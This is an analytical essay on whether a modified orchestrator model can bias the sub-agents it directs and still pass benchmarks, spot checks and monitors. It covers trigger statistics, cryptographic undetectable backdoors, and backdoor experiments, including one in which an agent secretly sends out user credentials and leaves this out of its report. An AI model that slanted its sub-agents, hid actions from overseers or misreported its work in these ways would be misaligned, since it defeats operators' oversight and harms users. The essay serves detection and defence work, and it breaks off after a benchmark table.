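# Can a Modified Orchestrator Model Pass Operational Checks While Distorting the Sub-Agents It Directs?

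## What an orchestrator controls and what operational checks measure

Many AI products that look like a single assistant are several language models working together. One model, the orchestrator, splits the user's request into parts and gives each part to another model, called a sub-agent, with a brief containing the instructions and background material it needs. When the sub-agents finish, the orchestrator reads their results and writes the answer the user sees. Ordinary software around the models, called the harness, supplies tools, memory, permissions and message passing. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), a paper on the architecture of agent systems, describes this hierarchical arrangement as common and well suited to companies, because it simplifies delegation and retries and keeps responsibility in one place.

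It also concentrates a great deal of influence in one place. Could an orchestrator that someone has fine-tuned or edited pass the checks an operator normally runs and still distort what the other models do? Researchers have shown separately that hidden behaviour in a single model can get through routine testing and that agents can sway other agents. As far as is known, nobody has publicly tested whether a modified orchestrator can steer unmodified sub-agents and still pass the ordinary checks.

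### One purchase, step by step

An invented example shows where the influence lies. A food manufacturer wants new packaging machines and hands the job to a purchasing team of four models: an orchestrator and three sub-agents, one each for search, cost and risk. Three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, make suitable machines. Someone has altered the orchestrator so that it leans slightly towards Birch. The sub-agents are exactly as their developers released them. (All the names and figures are made up.)

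The orchestrator first splits the task into three jobs: a list of suppliers, a cost comparison and a risk review. It could have added a fourth, on how quickly each supplier gets a mechanic to a broken machine, which is Birch's weak point. No sub-agent receives that question, so none makes a mistake by leaving it unanswered.

The orchestrator then chooses a sub-agent for each piece of work. It could send the suppliers' delivery records to the risk sub-agent, which would treat late shipments as a warning sign, or to the cost sub-agent, which puts a price on delay. It sends them to the cost sub-agent, and Birch's two late shipments are recorded as a small cost in a spreadsheet. In bigger systems the orchestrator has more control over delegation, because it also picks the sub-agent's underlying model and tools. *AOrchestra* (2026) represents each delegation as four settings: instruction, context,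 tools and model.

A modified orchestrator probably has the most room to distort its sub-agents' work in the briefs it writes for them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) says a good brief contains an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The company learned this from bad briefs. When its lead agent, which nobody had tampered with, wrote short, vague instructions, one sub-agent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

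In the purchasing team, the brief for the cost sub-agent sets the comparison period. Alder's machines cost €1.00 million plus €60,000 a year in upkeep, and Birch's cost €0.90 million plus €90,000 a year. Birch is cheaper over three years, at €1.17 million against €1.18 million, but Alder is cheaper over five, at €1.30 million against €1.35 million. The brief specifies three years, which is a defensible period, and the cost sub-agent calculates the totals correctly.

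The orchestrator also selects the context that each sub-agent gets to read. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to plan a task as a series of steps. Each step specifies the text of a subtask, the worker that will do it, and which earlier results that worker may see. In the purchasing example, the risk sub-agent receives Birch's latest safety audit and an Alder audit from two years ago, and it summarises both faithfully.

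When results come back, the orchestrator accepts or rejects them. The first risk review mildly favours Alder, and the orchestrator returns it for more detail. It would have accepted a first draft that favoured Birch. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides the orchestrator's work a little differently and counts the decision to stop as a separate part of it. That decision matters here too, because a team can stop looking as soon as the favoured supplier is ahead.

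In its final answer, the orchestrator recommends Birch because it has the lowest three-year cost, a clean recent audit and an acceptable delivery record, and it names Alder as a sound alternative. Every statement in the recommendation is true. A buyer who read all three sub-agents' reports would find competent work that supports the conclusion.

The sub-agents might not notice a slanted brief, since there is some evidence that specialized agents attend only to their own part of a task. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 business tasks that set profit against ethics. The software teams split the work into subproblems, and no agent kept track of the ethical goal. In the consultancy tasks, agents with narrow roles concentrated on those roles. The study used models as released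 and tested ethics, not supplier choice, and the gap between teams and single agents shrank considerably with one newer model. It therefore supports only the narrow point that agents can do every part well without any of them checking the whole. Experiments are needed to measure how much a slanted brief affects a real sub-agent.

### What the usual checks measure

An operational check is a routine test of whether the system works. Operators use various names for these, but the list is fairly standard.

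| Check | What it measures | What happens with the Birch recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Share of standard problems, with known answers, that the system gets right | No effect; supplier choice has no answer key |
| Acceptance test | Performance on a fixed set of sample jobs before launch | Passes if the samples require a sound choice, since Birch is one |
| Task success | Share of jobs that reach the required end state | Counts as a success |
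| Format validation | Whether plans, messages and answers have the expected structure | Passes |
| Content filter | Presence of forbidden or dangerous material | Nothing to flag |
| Cost and speed monitoring | Money and time per job | Close to normal |
| Spot check | Whether a person or a grading model finds a sampled answer accurate and reasonable | Probably passes |

In Anthropic's account of such checks, the team began with about 20 queries that resembled real use. That was enough at the time because early changes had large effects; a reworded prompt might lift the success rate from 30% to 80%. A language model then graded outputs against five criteria: factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. The Birch recommendation would do well on all five. Even completeness, which seems the most likely to expose the problem, covers only the aspects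 the user requested, and the food manufacturer never mentioned repair times.

For agents that change data over many turns, Anthropic recommends judging the final state rather than each step, because agents can take different valid routes to the same goal. This is sensible, but it moves attention away from the steps where an orchestrator can influence its sub-agents.

Human testers did catch one bias. They noticed that early versions of the research system consistently chose content farms, pages written to rank high in search engines, over academic PDFs and other authoritative sources. Nobody had planted this bias, and the automated evaluations had missed it, so spot checks shouldn't be dismissed. But the bias was consistent, and it was visible in the citations to anyone who knew what a good source looked like. A small preference among three respectable suppliers is much harder for a tester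 to notice. Anthropic's routine monitoring might not help either. To protect privacy, it covers agents' decision patterns and interaction structures but not the contents of individual conversations, which include details like the three-year period in the cost brief.

Tests designed for orchestrators have a similar gap. *OrchBench* (2026) scores plans in isolation, in a simulator. The planner receives a graph of tasks and their dependencies, assigns the tasks to agents and declares which results pass from one agent to another. A missing hand-off lowers the simulated quality. This is a useful test of how well the planner divides work, but it can't score the wording of briefs because the plan consists only of agent pools, assignment rules and transfers.

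Researchers who study attacks consider an attack stealthy when it leaves task success largely unchanged. *The Show-Up Attack* (2026), which studies a malicious sub-agent that tries to take over delegation from its supervisor, measures stealth as the task success rate in clean runs minus the rate under attack. When the difference is near zero, an operator who monitors only success rates has little evidence of the attack.

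### Orchestrators with trained weights

This matters in practice because several companies now train models to orchestrate, though many orchestrators are still general-purpose models with a long prompt.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained the orchestrator for the agent swarm in Kimi K2.5. The orchestrator learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) while the sub-agents stay frozen, and it can direct up to 100 of them over up to 1,500 steps. The reward has three terms, for creating sub-agents in parallel, for the share of subtasks they finish, and for the outcome of the whole task. The first two fade to zero during training, so by the end only the outcome counts. A second post from Kimi compares using the swarm to hiring a chief executive who recruits researchers, analysts and fact-checkers without further involvement from the user. Zhang reports that the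 next version, K2.6, went up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, and considers Kimi the clearest public case of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run sub-agents, but neither company has disclosed whether it trains the coordination itself.

Orchestrator models can be small. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator from the open model Qwen3-8B. The orchestrator calls larger models as tools, and its reward combines correctness, cost, speed and the user's stated preferences among tools. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, while GPT-5 with basic tools scored 35.1% at roughly three times the cost per question. Conductor, built by Nielsen and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI, has 7 billion parameters and needed only 960 training problems. It averaged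 77.3 over seven benchmarks, while GPT-5, the best of its workers, averaged 74.8 alone.

Sakana AI has since turned this research into a product. According to its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the basic version, Fugu, sends each input to a single worker model without writing a brief, while the larger version composes workflows of several agents. In Fugu, the company trains a small selection head that scores the available workers, and scaling factors on some of the orchestrator's existing weights. These parameters, whose total number Sakana AI calls "extremely small", determine which company's model handles each input.

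Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, presents the system's handling of selection, delegation, verification and synthesis internally, behind one interface, as an advantage. To a buyer's code, the system looks like one model. The weights behind that interface also change after release. In the *Sakana Fugu* code repository, the company writes that it continuously updates the pool of workers and retrains its coordinators as new models appear.

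Training rewards these systems mostly for the same things that operational checks measure. The Conductor earns 0 for a plan that the software cannot parse, 0.5 for a valid plan that ends in a wrong answer and 1 for a right answer. All plans that end in the right answer earn the same reward, whatever their briefs contain. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), a newer method that also updates only the orchestrator, rewards task performance, low cost and completeness (plans that are well formed and executable). Rewards like these would do little to discourage a lean that neither lowers accuracy nor raises cost, and tests built on the same quantities would do little to detect it. This is an inference from the published reward designs. None of these teams reports looking for such a lean, and nothing suggests that anyone planted one in their orchestrators.

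### How the weights change, and who can change them

A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A modified orchestrator is one whose weights somebody changed after its original release or approval. There are four main ways to change them. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples or rewards. An adapter is a small extra set of weights that loads alongside the original model and shifts its behaviour. A merge combines the weights of two or more checkpoints, in the simplest case by averaging them. Sakana AI notes that merging requires access to the weights and usually compatible architectures, which mostly confines it to open models. A direct edit alters selected weights to change a particular behaviour, without an ordinary training run.

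None of these is suspicious in itself. Companies often fine-tune models on their own records. A purchasing orchestrator trained on ten years of orders from buyers who liked Birch could learn to favor Birch without anyone intending it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists many parties who could deliberately modify an orchestrator. The original developer has the most power because it controls the training, the evaluation and the records of where a checkpoint came from. The list also includes third parties who fine-tune a released model, publish an adapter or a merge, compress the weights, or run the service that distributes the files, as well as insiders at the operator who can overwrite the stored checkpoint. If a vendor hosts the orchestrator, the operator never holds the weights, so an insider there would need other means, and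 the operator has to rely on the vendor to say which version is running.

Companies often replace the model in an application and leave the rest unchanged. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year and kept the surrounding application. Among the companies that had swapped, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering. The survey covers production models in general, not orchestrators specifically, but it shows that a modified orchestrator could come in during a routine swap, when a busy team is mainly concerned with whether everything still works.

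### Misled, backdoored or biased

An orchestrator with unmodified weights can also misdirect its team if the text it reads is misleading. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) demonstrates this with false descriptions of the available workers. One type of description raised the share of subtasks with excessive requirements from 39.6% to 54.4% and increased running time by 39%. Another type changed the planner's assignments without increasing resource use. All three types that targeted the assignments lowered task success, though none changed the user's objective. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines the choice of sub-agent. In one case, the orchestrator gave execution rights to a sub-agent falsely labelled as belonging to the orchestrator's own model family, while the sub-agent that really belonged to that family could only inspect.

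An attacker can also work through the tools that a team of agents uses. In *Collaborative Shadows* (2025), the attacker spreads pieces of a hidden behaviour across these tools, and the pieces combine when a particular user instruction makes the team call the tools. This attack is among the closest published work to a modified orchestrator, but it doesn't change any model's weights.

The difference matters most for the repair. In the experiments with false worker descriptions, a defence called DescGuard moved both the planning measures and the task success rate back towards normal. Cleaning up the incoming text would not fix a bias in the weights, so the operator would have to replace the checkpoint. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and look for a fault in the weights when it is in the instructions. *AOrchestra* includes a method that improves an orchestrator by rewriting its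 standing instructions without changing its weights. Someone could also slant those instructions, and an operator who compared checkpoints would find them identical. Matsuoka points out that compromises in different places can leave the same record of tool calls but need different forensic evidence.

Changes to the weights again fall into two cases. One is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. Matsuoka writes it as a policy with a switch T, which depends on the input, the surroundings, the stored memory and the state of the harness. The system follows the malicious policy when T = 1 and the benign one when T = 0. A purchasing orchestrator with a backdoor would treat the three suppliers evenly for months, then push Birch hard on the one contract that met the condition. Tests that never meet the condition exercise only the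 benign policy, however many the operator runs. Because T can depend on the harness, a clean result for the same checkpoint in a plain chat window is very weak evidence of how it will behave in the harness.

A standing bias slightly shifts the orchestrator's behavior in all or most tasks, without needing a trigger. Each test therefore provides a little evidence of the bias, but rarely enough to detect it. The chance of missing it depends on its size and on the number of comparisons.

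Unmodified models also have standing biases. When Su and colleagues gave off-the-shelf models a choice of other models to call, GPT-5 mostly called the smaller GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 35.1% with basic tools to 21.2% once it could also delegate to other models, and Su and colleagues attribute the drop to this bias. A benchmark can expose this kind of bias because it leads to fewer correct answers, but it would miss the preference for Birch, which does not reduce the number of answers a benchmark would count as correct.

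Finding a bias in an orchestrator doesn't show that somebody put it there. To check, an auditor needs a clean reference, which is a trusted, unmodified checkpoint that can run the same purchasing tasks with the same sub-agents and documents. If the clean reference also favours Birch, the cause may be the documents, the prompt or the original training. If only the suspect checkpoint does, the change in the weights is the likely explanation, provided there are enough paired runs to rule out chance.

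## What passing a test can and cannot prove

If an operator gives an orchestrator 500 test tasks and sees no failures, that is evidence, but its strength depends on what might be wrong. If the orchestrator has a backdoor, the 500 tasks may not have included its trigger. If it has a standing bias, the bias was present throughout, but the operator may have mistaken it for ordinary variation between runs. If the scoring gives full marks to distorted answers, running more tasks would hardly help.

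### A policy with a condition

The switch between two policies that Matsuoka uses to represent a backdoor can be written like this, with s for the situation the system is in:

$$P_\theta(a \mid s)=\begin{cases}P_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=1\\ P_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=0\end{cases}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a system with weights θ produces output or action a. The situation s consists of the current input x, the surroundings (such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents), any stored memory or configuration, and the state of the harness. T is 1 when the trigger condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. An attacker wants the malicious policy to work reliably when T = 1 and the benign policy to stay as useful as before when T = 0, with few accidental activations. Operational checks mostly measure usefulness when T = 0, so a competent attacker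 will have worked hard to pass them.

A chat window holds most of these variables fixed, so the tester can vary only x. It has no tools or retrieved documents, its memory is usually empty, and its harness is unlike the one the orchestrator will work in. If T depends partly on which tools the system has, it may equal 0 for every message anyone could type, and a million chat prompts would then give the same clean result as ten. Matsuoka therefore concludes that tests in a chat interface cannot certify how a checkpoint will behave inside a different harness.

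A chat window is an especially poor place to test an orchestrator, because the orchestrator has no sub-agents there. It writes no briefs, selects no documents for other agents and sends no reports back for revision, so even a bias that needs no trigger might not appear.

The harness also affects how much harm a test can reveal. Matsuoka notes that the same malicious policy might produce only some suspicious text in a chat, fail harmlessly in a read-only sandbox, and destroy files in a harness that gives the model a command line and broad permissions. A tester who sees slightly odd text in a chat has therefore learned little about what the policy would do in another harness.

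It helps a lot to test the orchestrator in its real harness, with its real sub-agents, and to repeat the tests when the harness changes, but these tests can't cover every condition. Twenty yes-or-no features of a task and its surroundings allow 1,048,576 combinations, and a condition can also depend on what happened several turns earlier.

### How many tests a rare trigger needs

Assume from here on that the operator uses the right harness, picks tasks at random from real work, and would notice the hidden behaviour if it appeared. Suppose the trigger condition holds in 1 task in 10,000. One random test misses it with probability 0.9999, and 500 independent tests all miss it with probability 0.9999^500, or about 95.1%. The operator therefore has about a 4.9% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 tests.

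| Trigger condition holds in | Chance that 500 tests meet it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 100 | 99.3% | 300 |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 39% | 3,000 |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 4.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 task in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 3,000,000 |

Five hundred tests are enough to detect a distortion with a common trigger but very unlikely to detect one with a rare trigger. The operator doesn't know how common the trigger is.

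After 500 tests without a failure, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most about 0.6%. Medical researchers calculate the same kind of limit when nobody in a small trial has a serious side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact upper limit p for the true rate as the solution of (1 − p)^n = α, where n is the number of patients and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a shortcut called the rule of three, which is to divide 3 by the number of patients. With 500 tests in place of patients, both methods give about 0.6%.

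So the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.6%. That may be good enough for a tool that suggests restaurants, but an orchestrator with 10,000 purchasing tasks a month could misdirect nearly 60 of them and stay within that limit. A trigger that occurs once in 10,000 tasks is far rarer than 0.6%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) separates this problem of scale from the problem of unrepresentative tests. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so an evaluation can miss failures that later appear in use even if its queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. The chat window is a case of unrepresentative testing, which more tests of the same kind won't fix. The 1-in-10,000 trigger is only a problem of scale, so more tests do help, but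 the number needed soon becomes impractical as failures get rarer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats simple sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. At 1 in a billion, a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once would take about 3 billion tests.

Jones and colleagues use a cleverer way to estimate rare events. They sample many answers to each query in a small evaluation set and measure how often the unwanted behaviour appears, even when it is very rare. They then extrapolate from the riskiest of these queries to the riskiest ones in a much larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk for 86% of the misuse cases.

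The method would probably miss a well-made backdoor. It relies on queries that look safe but still occasionally produce the bad behaviour, for example once in a thousand attempts. In Matsuoka's formula, the benign policy answers every query with T = 0, so the evaluation set may contain no such queries. The method might detect a badly made backdoor that sometimes produces the bad behaviour even when T = 0. Otherwise, the operator can only report that the behaviour never appeared in the sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a behaviour is much rarer than 1 in n, a sample of n will almost always contain none of it, so the result can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

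An operator can improve the odds of finding a trigger by guessing where an attacker would use it. Suppose the trigger occurs in only 1 of 10,000 tasks overall but in 1 of 50 of the largest contracts. About 150 tests on the largest contracts would then give a 95% chance of encountering it. This seems well worth doing, since a hidden preference would be most profitable there. But if the guess is wrong, the extra tests may barely improve the odds.

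### How many tests a small bias needs

Return to the purchasing team, and take only tasks in which Alder and Birch are equally good choices. Suppose that the clean reference picks Birch in 50% of them and the modified orchestrator picks it in 53%. The operator gives each checkpoint its own random group of n tasks and compares the two percentages. By convention, the operator accepts a 5% chance of raising an alarm when there is no real difference (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a difference that is real (80% power). The standard formula for the size of each group is:

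$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares for the two checkpoints, p̄ is their average, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53% takes about 4,350 tasks in each group, while detecting a shift from 50% to 60% takes about 390. The difference between the shares is squared in the denominator, so detecting a bias half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks.

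With 500 tasks in each group, the operator has only about a 16% chance of detecting the three-point shift. The operator will probably report "no significant difference", which a manager may read as "no difference".

If a vendor's orchestrator makes 10,000 such choices a year across all its customers, even a three-point increase gives Birch 300 extra orders, worth €270 million at €0.90 million each. An individual customer could hardly detect this from its own records, because a manufacturer that buys machines 40 times a year would need more than a century to accumulate 4,350 purchases. It would have to invent test tasks instead, and those might not resemble real work.

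The calculation also assumes that the auditor already suspects Birch, which lowers the number of tasks needed. Someone who checks 20 suppliers separately at 5% significance should expect about one false alarm even when the orchestrator has no bias. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 20, which raises the requirement for each supplier from 4,350 tasks per group to about 8,300. The tasks must also be reasonably independent, since a hundred rewordings of one purchase provide much less evidence than a hundred different purchases. Running both checkpoints on the same tasks, however, can reduce the number of tasks needed.

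### When both outcomes pass

Often the check wouldn't register the difference, although everything so far assumes it would. Suppose the grader passes any recommendation of a sound supplier, and both Alder and Birch are sound. The modified orchestrator could choose Birch 53% of the time, or every time, and still have the same pass rate as the clean reference. If p₁ and p₂ in the formula are these two equal pass rates, the denominator is zero and no number of tests is enough. Four million runs would only give the operator a very precise estimate of the pass rate, which contains no information about the bias.

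The same applies to a backdoor. In 30,000 tests, a 1-in-10,000 trigger would appear three times on average. If the hidden behaviour is to push Birch on those contracts, and Birch is acceptable, the grader passes all three and the operator records 30,000 successes. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 0.01%. That estimate is correct for failures as the grader defines them, but it doesn't help the operator detect the backdoor.

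*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises people who read that a drug trial found no serious side effects to ask how many patients the trial included and for how long, and also how thorough its methods were for detecting them. Operators usually know how many tests they ran, but they may have thought much less about what the tests could detect.

Hu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* that a monitor, no matter how strong, can detect only what is distinguishable from benign traffic in the data it observes.

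To detect these distortions, the operator needs to record more than pass or fail. If the operator logs which supplier won, the 4,350 tasks can help show whether the orchestrator favours one. Logging the comparison period in each brief, or the age of the audits that each sub-agent received, would expose other kinds of distortion. But somebody has to think of the right quantity to log first. An operator who logged only the winning suppliers would miss an orchestrator that treated the suppliers evenly but steered every buyer towards an expensive service contract.

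### What cryptographers have proved

Random tests are a rather weak way to look for a backdoor. A tester could instead choose inputs deliberately or study the model's weights. Cryptographers have proved that even these methods wouldn't be enough for some specially constructed models.

The best-known results are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In their example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model performs well when the bank tests it on applications it has held back. But Snoogle has kept a secret key, which lets it change a few digits in any application so that the model approves the loan. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no program that runs in a feasible time can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one with more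 than a negligible advantage over guessing.

Their result for black-box testers, who see only inputs and outputs, applies to any classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered and original models differ is as hard as forging a digital signature. Thirty thousand random tests will probably meet a 1-in-10,000 trigger condition, but no feasible number of tests, however well chosen, will find an input on which these two models differ. Seeing a few such inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones either. However, the construction is not designed to hide the signature-checking machinery from someone who inspects the model's internals.

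The white-box result is stronger because the tester can't tell the models apart even with the weights, the architecture and the training data. But it is also much narrower, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. The first type uses random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. Its guarantee assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption that also underlies post-quantum cryptography. The second type is a random ReLU network, named after a common rule for switching artificial neurons on and off. Its guarantee assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data.

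In both cases the malicious trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept, because practical networks usually start from random weights and then go through much more training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) identifies another limitation, which is that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs stronger than the ones the key provides.

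Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) later extended the theory to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their white-box construction relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The honest model must be scrambled in the same way, or an inspector could tell it apart from the backdoored one. For language models, the construction also needs a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. The researchers call their constructions "purely theoretical".

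Draguns and colleagues (2024) put cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They call the result an unelicitable backdoor because even a tester with the weights cannot feasibly find an input that activates it. This differs from being undetectable, since an inspector might notice that part of the network looks strange and still be unable to activate it.

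Two recent results cover deeper networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) target trained image classifiers of kinds used in practice, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard. Their proof compares the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original that has random noise in its weights. A tester with the original file would see immediately that somebody had changed it, but couldn't feasibly determine whether the change was only noise. The alteration also reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and a benchmark might well reveal the larger losses.

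Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that even a tester with unlimited computing power can detect only slightly better than by guessing. But the network must begin with a frozen random layer that compresses the input, its later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. An orchestrator fine-tuned from an ordinary language model has no such frozen layer, and finding such inputs is very different from steering a purchasing team.

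### Why this doesn't settle the matter for ordinary fine-tunes

These worst-case theorems show that someone with enough skill and control could build a model whose backdoor no efficient tester would find. They don't show that a company employee who fine-tunes an orchestrator on a few thousand slanted examples has built one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing methods can find statistical traces of the poisoning.

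Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, though they study a slightly different problem. Their defender sees one input while the model is running and has to judge whether that input is the trigger, rather than whether the whole model is clean. The attacker cannot choose the trigger freely. They prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the model comes from a class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For general circuits of moderate size, there is no efficient defence if obfuscation works. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but consider it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in an informal sense, because neural networks are hard to understand.

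*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes the most direct argument about fine-tunes. Suppose an attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples, which teach the model when to misbehave. For the model to recognise new triggers, the training algorithm must learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender who has the weights and equally many labelled examples can run the same algorithm to learn the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, both the attacker and the defender fail, even if the attacker uses a secret key.

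Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single position in the list. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied this rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 positions with secret multipliers. On new lists, both sides scored about 50%, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data. The two sides also had similar accuracy on three backdoor attacks from earlier research, with 79% to 90% for the attacker and 80% to 88% for the defender.

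This is good news, but less than the title suggests. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an operator with a suspicious checkpoint normally has none. Kaneko also tried to get examples by searching the backdoored model for inputs that set off the behaviour. That worked for simpler rules, but most runs failed on the most complicated one. The search was also given the exact phrase that the backdoor produced, and an operator who doesn't know that Birch is the favoured supplier has no such target. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing the rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights.

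Ordinary fine-tunes lack the cryptographic protection of the special constructions, but they might still be hard to detect with current methods. The theory does not show how hard, and only experiments can measure it, including those on deliberately backdoored "sleeper agent" models and on weight inspection.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove or weaken a backdoor, even an undetectable one, without finding out whether it exists. But their methods depend on mathematical properties of the correct answers, and it is hard to see what those properties would be for a question like "which supplier should we choose?", which has several correct answers.

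Most of this theory doesn't apply to a standing bias, because it has no secret key or trigger to protect it. A steady three-point preference for Birch changes how often Birch wins, and cryptography can't hide that change from anyone who records the winners and runs enough tasks against a clean reference. The bias could go undetected mainly because few operators would run thousands of comparisons to look for it.

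## Experiments on single models with hidden triggers

The theory doesn't settle how well an ordinary fine-tune can hide a backdoor, so researchers build backdoored models and measure them. Because they choose the trigger, they can measure two rates that an operator can't: how often the hidden behaviour appears with the trigger, called the attack success rate, and how often it appears without it.

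### Sleeper Agents

Much of this work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code in ordinary use but insert security flaws when the prompt contained a simple cue, such as a particular year. The hidden behaviour survived later safety training, as Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) recount in *Kerkoporta*.

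Part of that safety training was reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that another model rated as helpful, honest and harmless. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that in one configuration the triggered models even wrote slightly more flawed code afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues discussed chance and a general improvement in the models' abilities as possible reasons. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor, and that Hubinger and colleagues planted it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.

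Hubinger and colleagues built this behaviour into their models, so the results don't show that models develop it by themselves or that released models commonly contain it. Matsuoka grades evidence about attacks partly to separate these claims. Level A is a backdoor that researchers build and measure, Level B is security-relevant behaviour in a system or checkpoint that nobody tampered with for the study, and Level C is a confirmed malicious release or a real compromise. The agent experiments of 2026 are also Level A. An operator can use them to judge what a hostile fine-tune could do, but not to estimate how many exist.

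### A hidden tool call

An agent's output can be a command that the harness carries out at once, whereas flawed code does no damage until somebody runs it. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) took the role of a publisher who fine-tunes an open model and uploads it for others to use. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on conversations in which an assistant does software work by issuing commands.

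In ordinary use, the resulting agent issues the command needed to fulfill the user's request. When the system date meets the trigger condition, the agent also issues another command that sends the user's credentials to an outside address. Its reply describes only the work the user requested.

Pallakonda and colleagues made three backdoored versions of each model, one with fine-tuning alone and two with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With random variation in the output switched off, the six versions sent the credentials in 99.6% to 99.9% of triggered cases and in at most 0.6% of untriggered ones. In 95% to 97% of the successful attacks, the model sent the user's legitimate command alongside the malicious one.

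None of the replies mentioned the upload. When the original model saw the same command and its result in a conversation, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses. The fine-tuned models had therefore learned to omit it, although training did not reward this. An operator shouldn't treat an orchestrator's summary of its own work as a record of what it told its sub-agents.

The ordinary checks would have given little warning. This table shows average scores over 18 benchmarks. The clean fine-tune used the same procedure on the harmless half of the conversations.

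| Checkpoint | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 55.5 |
| Clean fine-tune | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Backdoored by fine-tuning | 45.5 | 55.4 |
| Backdoored, with reinforcement learning added | 45.6 and 46.2 | 56.1 and 55.6 |

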